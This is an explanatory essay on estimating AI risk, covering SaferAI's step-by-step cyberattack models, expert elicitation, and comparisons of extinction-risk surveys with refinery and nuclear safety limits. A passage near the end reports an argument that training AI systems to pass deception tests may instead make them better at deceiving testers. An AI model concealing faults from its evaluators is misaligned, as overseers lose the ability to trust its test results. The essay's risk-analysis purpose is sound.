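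Assessors usually handle this with *Monte Carlo simulation*, or repeated random sampling, which Krisper recommends in place of risk matrices. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. About 90% of the results then fall between 1 in 2.3 million and 1 in 17,000, and about 2% exceed the limit. The average is about 1 in 66,000, three times the best guess, because the high results raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. A company that reports only its best guess would therefore understate the expected risk.

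Larger errors can change the decision.

| What the company got wrong | Chance in a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 200,000 | Below |
| 100 people try, not 10 | 1 in 20,000 | Below |
| Everyone who tries gets past the safeguards | 1 in 20,000 | Below |
| Both | 1 in 2,000 | Five times above |

One event could cause both errors. If someone published a reliable way around the safeguards, anyone could get past them and more people would probably try. An assessor who tested each error separately would miss this and conclude that the model was safe to release.

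### A version of the method for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method needs changing. An engineer can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. A modern AI model doesn't divide into parts like these, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The adapted method therefore relies on structured judgement where an engineer would use failure records.

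The assessor first looks for hazards in four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow, and the parts of society or nature it could affect. Within these categories, the assessor imagines one feature at a time at its highest plausible level, keeps the others the same, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For example, a model with knowledge of chemical plants might become dangerous only when someone connects it to one. The assessor considers harm from success as well as from failure, because a system could plan an attack skilfully, make a mistake, or do both by carrying out a clever plan with side effects it did not account for.

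The assessor next traces each path from the system to the harm, working both forwards and backwards. They then rate severity and likelihood using standard tables with concrete reference points, and write down the assumptions and doubts at each step. A workbook combines the ratings into a report card for decision-makers.

The ratings are broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify a precise probability for a new and rare event. Broad bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If assessors know the probability of each of three steps only to within a band that spans a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a range that spans a factor of 1,000. The result can settle a decision only if that whole range is on one side of the limit.

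The method also favours breadth over depth, on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That makes sense when a company is looking for hazards it has missed. If a release decision depends on two or three paths, the company would need to study those in more detail.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed estimates so far concern hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models that they built at SaferAI, a research organisation, with outside experts. The nine scenarios range from an amateur who tricks a small firm into paying a false invoice to a leading state that steals missile designs. Each model uses the same formula:

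expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, to divide an attack's chance of success into steps. They first used incident data and case studies to estimate a baseline, the damage to expect if AI gave attackers no useful help. One expert reviewed each model.

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized business with *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the baseline, the gang has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its code, 70% of gaining wider privileges, 65% of spreading through the network, 80% of deploying the ransomware and about 30% of being paid. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance that an attack ends in payment, ignoring any steps that nearly always succeed. If AI raised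 each of the six chances by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, the overall chance would rise by 77%. A little help at every step can therefore raise the overall chance more than a lot of help at one step.

### How a test score became a probability

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. No formula converts a score on either benchmark into the probability that an attacker breaks into a business. The researchers therefore described a benchmark task to experts and asked them to estimate each figure in the risk model if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

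Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten figures and five tasks. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. This is a form of the *Delphi method*, whose core features, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

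The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some expected AI to bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that technical skill wasn't the main barrier, since the group LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that was good at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

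An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain of it. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts' ranges reflected this by correlating each expert's distance from the group average with the width of that expert's range. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they were far from the group. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to one figure. The panel had nine experts, so one careless answer can noticeably change the result.

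The nine experts worked only on the small-business ransomware model. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked one human expert to check the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The other eight models may therefore understate the risk considerably. But there is no simple correction, because language models in an earlier study cited by *Scalable Delphi* rated scenarios too positively and agreed only moderately with people.

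### What the models produced

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the false-invoice scenario. It fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools of the time might slow such skilled attackers down. However, part of the fall was due to the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

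Expected damage rose again when the researchers assumed an AI system that could reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. The causes of the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly allowed more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results are out of date because they predate GPT-6 Astra. The study's "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted.

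### From a benchmark to a real attack

The experts had assumed an AI system that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, but real systems don't follow this pattern so strictly. On BountyBench, the best system the researchers knew of had found five of the 47 flaws, the ones they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. To fit this into their model, they added the ranks, which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

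Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks can indicate whether a system has an ability, but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. For example, the largest increase from AI was in the false-invoice scenario, yet neither benchmark tests whether a system can write a convincing message to an accountant.

### From ability to attempt

An attacker who could launch twice as many attacks may choose not to. Some of the nine experts pointed out that extra attacks could attract the police. Data on such choices are scarce because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

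SaferAI's models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, as if it had no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A developer would need that factor before using the models to decide on a release. But the models also rely on experts to estimate average damage, which may lower the estimate, because people find it hard to allow for a rare attack that costs a thousand times more than usual.

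Biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened, whereas cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The paper recommends panels that include people who know biological weapons and people who work on defences, as well as general biosecurity experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Luca Righetti combined historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to estimate the probability of bioterrorism and the resulting damage from tests of AI capability.

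Researchers could check a model of hacking risk by seeing whether it predicts past losses, but Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks caused. It is also becoming harder to observe how much damage attacks cause without AI, as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step underestimates the overall risk when the same people tend to succeed at several steps. In the chemical plant example, 1 in 20 attackers breaks into the office network, and these are probably the most skilled. If their chance of reaching the controls is 1 in 10, rather than the 1 in 100 for attackers in general, the estimated overall risk rises from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000.

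The errors in the estimates can also be correlated. Suppose the company has misjudged how capable its model is, so all five figures are wrong in the same direction and by the same proportion. With the same ranges as before, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit rises from about 2% to about 18%.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their estimates are independent of one another, and their builders rarely justify this. Checking the assumption is laborious because each pair of estimates has to be examined, and the number of pairs rises from ten for five estimates to 45 for ten. SaferAI reduces the problem by asking experts to estimate the probability that an attacker succeeds at each step, given success at the one before.

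Jackson and others have proposed a more elaborate *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables influence which others. It includes defences as well as attacks, and estimates the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. But someone has to supply many more numbers. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond to them.

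### Paths nobody listed

Suppose the chemical company's estimate of 1 in 200,000 is right for the path it studied, but a disgruntled employee could use the model in a way that nobody considered, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of the same disaster. The total risk would be about 41 times the company's figure and twice its limit. Studying the original path more carefully would not reveal the error.

Nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI, because people use it in too many settings. SaferAI's nine scenarios lean towards familiar attacks, because the researchers favoured attacks that had been common. They acknowledge that their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack. Even when a known kind of attack has never happened, the baseline is zero, so an assessor can't express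 the added risk as a multiple of it.

### How nuclear estimates compared with experience

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melting. By 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 years combined, so at that rate the expected number of melted cores was less than one. At least five had melted: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

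The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. The three meltdowns at Fukushima also had a common cause, a tsunami that knocked out the power supply for cooling, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. But they show how wrong an estimate can be if it assumes that backups, or reactors, fail independently. A review for the US nuclear regulator had concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

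The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was better at identifying the main sources of risk than at estimating the total. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had received most of the attention. A leak and operators' mistakes both contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. People assessing AI risk have less data than the nuclear engineers, who had failure records for pumps and valves. If the nuclear experience is a guide, AI assessors' ranking of the weak points is likely to be more reliable than their estimate of the total risk.

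### Whether to use the numbers

Supporters of these estimates say a number gives people something specific to dispute. Murray and colleagues published uncertain figures partly for this reason. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, add that estimates let people compare dangers and measure how much a safeguard helps. In the chemical plant example, halving the chance at any one step halves the total, so the company could look for the step cheapest to improve. It might find that better protection at the plant achieves more than another filter on the model.

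Sceptics answer that people trust these estimates more than they should. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which promotes a different method, argues that relying on expert judgement weakens the claim that the estimates are close to the real risk, and that this makes them unusable. That goes too far, because a manager who rejects the estimate still has to decide, and will then rely on unwritten judgements.

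A more serious danger is that a company will adjust its figures until it passes. Suppose the estimate is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the company reduced two of its five figures by 30% each, the estimate would fall just below the limit. Both changes would be well within the range of expert disagreement, so no outsider could prove them wrong. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, disclosure of the risk models, and institutions to keep those models up to date. A company could also commit to its figures before testing the AI model and publish any later change with the reason for it.

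Even an honest risk estimate is a better reason to stop a release than to approve one, because any path to harm that the assessors missed can only add to the risk. A missed path could put the true risk above the limit when the estimate is below it, but it can't lower the risk if the known paths already exceed the limit.

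## Whether industrial risk limits apply to human extinction

The chemical plant example used an invented limit and an accident that would have killed people near one site. Some AI researchers fear a disaster that would kill everyone. An engineer has compared that danger with the limits oil refineries use and concluded that a refinery facing such a risk would shut down.

### The refinery comparison

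MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025, is a personal essay by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The engineer writes that managers at well-run American oil and gas companies reduce serious risks on a schedule and watch them closely in the meantime. They may shut the plant for the worst risks. They routinely accept, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing one person from a single source.

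The engineer's limit comes from experience, not a published rule. It matches HSE's upper limit for a member of the public, but HSE's figure limits the total risk to one person, while the engineer's limits the risk from one hazard. A refinery with 500 hazards, all at the engineer's limit, would average about one death every 20 years.

The engineer then takes human extinction to be the worst credible outcome of advanced AI. For its likelihood, the essay uses a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. The engineer thinks the true chance is much higher, but needs only a rough category for the matrix. Even 5% is 500 times the refinery limit for an accident that kills one person, and extinction would kill about 8 billion. The essay argues that a mature industry would stop work immediately and keep its most senior experts on the problem until their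 estimates converged on a far lower chance.

The engineer warns against taking the comparison at face value, because the survey figure is the total risk from a whole field and the refinery figure is the yearly risk from one source. It also leaves out the benefits of safe AI, the people whose lives AI might improve, and the people who might never be born. The essay still argues that the risk would be extraordinary even if it were a few orders of magnitude lower.

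### What researchers were estimating

The survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three versions of the question. The first is about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covers only the next 100 years, and the third covers only cases where people can't control advanced AI. For the first version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers.

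In a newer survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median for the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

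Opinion varies widely around these medians. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The survey also combines extinction with *disempowerment*, in which people survive but permanently lose any meaningful influence over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes, and distinguishes both from the permanent collapse of civilisation. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is small. The refinery essay therefore overstates the survey's finding when it presents 5–10% as the chance of extinction. A severity scale that counts deaths might also give disempowerment a score of zero, even though it could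 be a terrible outcome.

Some critics think the survey inflates the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity.

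AI Impacts has good evidence that its result didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to take the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. But this evidence doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, because the questions could influence everyone who reads them.

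In an experiment that AI Impacts cites, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than estimates given without that prompt. A similar change would turn 10% into about 1 in 10 million. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that researchers who have thought hard about advanced AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. These are fair reasons not to divide the survey's answers by a million, but the result suggests that people have little to anchor their estimates of an unprecedented event.

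Individual researchers' estimates are also hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view, and that he considered the risk from current models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, with no period stated, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An assessor would have to convert these three figures to the same period and assumptions before placing them on the same matrix.

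### Compton's three in a million

The refinery essay also compares the survey with a limit from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen and destroy all life. In the version the essay quotes, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was above 3 in 1,000,000, and he chose this limit before anyone had done the calculations. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times as high.

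The evidence for this limit is weak. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* attributes it to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the first bomb test. Nautilus also describes it differently, as a condition for the whole project to proceed rather than for Compton to stay.

Compton's number was a limit on the risk he would accept, but it later came to be treated as an estimate of the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes a letter by a writer named Dudley, who took the figure from Buck's article more than a decade after it appeared. The physicist Hans Bethe replied that, contrary to Dudley's claim, there had never been "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million". Bethe considered ignition "simply impossible".

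If Bethe was right, the physicists didn't need a limit on probability, because they understood the relevant laws well enough to rule the accident out. Someone less sure of their calculations could still ask how likely a mistake was. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation to check, so they could take a standard from this episode but not a method for meeting it.

The Manhattan Project also continued while the danger was in doubt. According to Nautilus, Compton and Robert Oppenheimer felt they had to continue because Germany might build a bomb first, and they tried to quantify the risk as they went. Only exploding a bomb could ignite the air, so they could keep designing one and still have a clear last moment to stop. An AI developer may not have such a moment, because a capable model might do harm during training or internal use, before any decision to release it.

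### Extending the line to 8 billion deaths

Three in a million sounds strict, but with 8 billion people at risk it amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. An industrial limit that takes account of the number of deaths would be far lower. An assessor could find it by extending an existing limit along a line with a slope of −1. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, notes that such a slope in American dam safety guidelines represents a constant expected loss of life per year. Starting from the refinery limit of one death at 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit for extinction is

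(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 trillion a year

If Compton's figure applied to a single year, it would allow 240 million times as much risk as this.

The result varies greatly with the starting point and the slope. The next table extends the HSE and Dutch limits in the same way.

| Starting point | Slope | Yearly limit for 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery: 1 death at 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 1 in 80 trillion |
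| HSE: 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | −1 | 1 in 800 billion |
| HSE: 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | −2 | About 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Netherlands: 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 | −2 | About 1 in 6 × 10²² |

For extinction, the strictest figure is about 80 billion times lower than the most lenient. For an accident that kills 50 people, HSE's limit is 1 in 5,000 a year and the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times lower. A regulator can settle a disagreement of that size by looking at real sites and deciding what their neighbours should tolerate, as ministers did at Canvey Island, but nobody can do this for extinction.

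The line also treats extinction as only slightly worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. The limit for an event that killed all 8 billion people would be only about 1% lower than the limit for one that killed 7.9 billion. Yet the 100 million survivors of the smaller disaster might rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

No developer could show that it met any limit in the table. After *n* years without an extinction, the 95% upper limit on the annual probability is about 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the risk is below 1 in 80 trillion a year would take about 240 trillion years. A theoretical argument could in principle support a lower probability than any test could, but the chance that it contained a mistake would be much higher than 1 in 80 trillion. Zamalloa-Chion favours great caution about AI but doesn't want regulators to demand "fake low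 probabilities backed up by clever experiments". A limit this low would either prohibit the activity or encourage developers to produce such probabilities.

Large disasters that society would survive are easier to compare with industrial limits. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on AI causing over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, if developers and governments add no further safeguards. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 48 a year. HSE's line with a slope of −1 would allow a million deaths only once in 100 million years. But the experts' definition also covers a financial loss of $100 billion without the deaths, which is probably much more likely. We therefore can't tell from their estimate how far the risk of a million deaths is above the line.

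### A limit that needs no extrapolation

HSE's limit on *individual* risk avoids most of these difficulties. HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction would give every person at least a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death. An extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year therefore exceeds an ordinary safety limit, even if the number of deaths and the loss of future generations are given no extra weight.

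To apply this limit, an assessor has to convert the survey's total probabilities into yearly ones. The next table gives yearly figures for three answers, with the total spread evenly over each of two periods, on the pessimistic assumption that the whole probability refers to extinction.

| Total chance | Yearly chance over 10 years | Yearly chance over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lower quartile) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
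| 10% (median) | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 |
| 25% (upper quartile) | 1 in 35 | 1 in 350 |

Converting the median to a yearly risk lowers it considerably, but even spread over a century it is still about 10 times HSE's limit. Only the lower quartile spread over a century meets the limit, and only just. If nine-tenths of the median answer referred to disempowerment rather than death, the median would also meet the limit over a century, but not over a decade. Spreading the risk evenly may also be misleading, because the danger might be concentrated in the few years when developers first build systems more capable than people.

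People face the combined risk from every company, so someone has to set a limit for the whole field and divide it among the companies. A company might argue that it is responsible for only its own share of the risk. If the field's yearly risk were 1%, it would take 100 equally risky companies to bring each one's share down to 1 in 10,000. Judging each share separately repeats the mistake of the worksheet that split the agitator hazard into ten lines.

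### Lives that AI might save

Like refineries, AI has benefits, and a cost–benefit analysis would weigh them against its risks. Suppose an advanced AI system would halve the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. Delaying it by one year would result in 30 million more deaths. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

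The calculation assumes that people will get the medical benefits as long as they don't go extinct. A reader commenting on Hanania's article disputes this, arguing that in many of the futures where people survive, AI never becomes more capable than humans and so wouldn't cure every disease. An AI system powerful enough to do so would also be more capable of killing people, so it would be wrong to combine the benefits of a very powerful system with the average risk across all systems.

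Many researchers seem to accept the trade. Portfolio reports that 34% of those surveyed in 2024 favoured slower development over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% a faster one. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, at least a third of them apparently didn't favour slowing down. They may expect large benefits, doubt that a slowdown would help, or not take their own figures literally.

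HSE's rules are less flexible, because benefits normally can't justify a risk to the public above the upper limit. HSE makes exceptions for emergency crews, so supporters of rapid development could argue that saving 30 million lives a year justifies one too. But crews take on the danger themselves, whereas an AI developer would impose it on everyone else.

### If one company stops and another continues

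Closing a refinery removes the danger it posed, but if a careful AI company stops, a careless one might take its place. Suppose the careful company's system would carry a 10% risk of extinction and its rival's would carry 15%. Stopping would increase the risk if the rival were certain to continue, but reduce it if stopping created more than a one in three chance that the rival would stop too.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that AI companies hesitate to slow down because a rival could continue, according to Financial Express. Each company can also believe that it is the careful one, and they could all end up running a risk that none would have chosen alone. Governments may face a similar choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk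 of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in exchange for leading the world in AI.

Competition gives a company good reason to doubt that stopping on its own would help, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. A plant manager couldn't defend an unguarded machine by saying that a competitor's was worse, because the same regulator can inspect both. Giving one regulator that power over competing AI companies would require an agreement between countries.

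The refinery essay favours an international ban on building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Its author guesses that a ban would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 5%, the two measures together would lower it to 1 in 20,000 at best, which is still about 17 times Compton's reported limit.

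### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

Some people who give high estimates admit they are guessing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk but that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that a prediction of extinction with no stated date or means can't be disproved.

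AI Impacts agrees that its survey is not a reliable forecast, but replies that every AI policy already depends on a guess about the future. A government that leaves AI unregulated is also guessing at the risk, even if it never writes the guess down.

Uncertainty also doesn't automatically bring a risk below a limit. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that the chance of extinction is zero, as the sceptics believe, and gives 1% weight to the worried researchers' estimate of 10%. The average is 1 in 1,000. To get below Compton's figure, the regulator would have to give the worried researchers less than a 1 in 33,000 chance of being right.

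Regulators should weigh a prediction of catastrophe by the evidence for how it would happen. Otherwise, they might have to ban a new telescope because someone predicted it would end the world and they gave that prediction a 1 in 33,000 chance of being right. For AI, people can at least argue about the steps that would lead to disaster. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much more capable AI system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of the steps right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Researchers can test parts of this disagreement, such as how much AI helps people in a laboratory. The results would give a regulator better grounds for weighing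 the two positions than another survey would.

### No accident to learn from

Industries revise their risk limits and estimates when accidents show that they were wrong. Engineers could compare the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of how often reactor cores would melt with the number that later did. If an AI developer underestimated the risk of human extinction and it happened, nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

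The refinery essay explains why smaller AI accidents might not provide a warning. Engineers distinguish an *evident* failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from a *hidden* one, such as a flat spare in the boot. A refinery can run normally for years with a stuck emergency valve, until a furnace malfunctions and nobody can shut off the fuel. The essay argues that developers can create hidden failures in AI systems by training them to pass tests for deception. The training may make a system honest or better at deceiving the testers, and either system would pass. Incidents could therefore fall because a system is safer or because it hides its faults.

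Some outcomes short of extinction would also prevent correction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could survive such an event and still be unable to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that claiming harm is permanent requires more evidence than claiming it is severe or prolonged. To call disempowerment permanent, an assessor would have to show that people had lost both control and the means to recover.

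### Nobody to give consent

Industrial limits protect people a regulator can identify. The technician can ask about the agitator, refuse to enter the tank or look for another job, though perhaps with serious consequences. People near a chemical plant can object to it or move away. Extinction would kill people who had never used an AI system or heard of the company that built it, and they couldn't avoid the danger by moving.

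Industrial safety law also depends on people being alive after an accident to enforce it. A British company that skips a precaution may have to defend that choice in court, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. After human extinction, no one would be left to bring a case, hear it or pay damages. A penalty could influence a developer only if a regulator imposed it for running the risk, before any harm occurred.

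A vote would be better than a decision by one company's executives, but one country's voters can't consent for the rest of the world. NDTV cites a poll in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI development, but people elsewhere would bear the same risk under whatever rules the United States adopted. Future generations can't vote, and they would never exist if AI caused human extinction. Some of the people deciding for them would be people who hope AI will cure their own illnesses before they die.
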